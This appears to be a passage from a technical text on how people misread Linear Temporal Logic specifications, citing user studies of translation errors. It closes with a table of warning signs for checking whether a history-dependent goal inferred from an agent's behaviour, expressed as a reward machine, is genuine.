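Translating a single formula is easier than working out everything it allows. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students who had studied LTL and researchers who had used it. Across three rounds (57 students, 29 researchers and 11 students), 15% to 24% of translations from LTL into English were wrong, as were 28% to 47% of translations from English into LTL. The researchers made the fewest errors in both directions.

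A common mistake was to overlook that "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" is true only if $\psi$ eventually happens. Someone who made this mistake would think that the clause "$G\,\neg yellow$" in the forward-looking recharge formula was redundant. The clause is needed because, without it, an agent that got wet and never recharged would violate the drying rule as well as the requirement to recharge.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) reports errors even among 24 people recruited through a specialist symposium. They were wrong on 8% of questions about whether a trace satisfied a formula, 20% of descriptions and 34% of written formulas. One of the survey's formulas was "always next red", which no finite trace can satisfy, because "next" is false at the last position.

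*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes giving non-experts timeline pictures and short explanations that link each part of a formula to the original requirement. These aids may help, but the English versions in Siu and colleagues' study are a reason to test them first. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose between several specifications and showing examples alongside each one. For an inferred goal, the most useful examples are traces on which it and its closest alternative give different results. These experiments tested formulas and decision trees, so they do not show how well people understand diagrams of reward machines.

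A short formula or a neat diagram is therefore weak protection against error. An investigator should have a program work out what the inferred goal permits, and watch for these signs in the results:

| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The number of nodes keeps growing as the investigator adds histories | The tolerance is too strict, the agent is counting steps, the state leaves something out, or there is no compact goal |
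| A small change in the tolerance, the prior or $\alpha$ produces a different machine | The evidence is weak, and the settings are deciding the result |
| The agent seems careless, but its mistakes follow particular events | The hypothesis lacks a memory variable |
| A table of habits or a memoryless reward predicts held-out choices equally well | Those choices provide no evidence for a history-dependent goal |
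| The machine predicts well on the original map and badly on a new one | The agent follows a route, the labels do not match what it responds to, or it cannot navigate the new map |
| The machine beats its closest rival but loses to a coin toss | Both machines are wrong |
| A clause holds on every route the environment allows | The clause describes the map and may have nothing to do with the goal |
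| Editing the supposed memory works no better than a random edit | The network does not use that memory, or stores it elsewhere as well |
| The method finds compact goals in networks with random weights | The method finds goals whether or not they exist |
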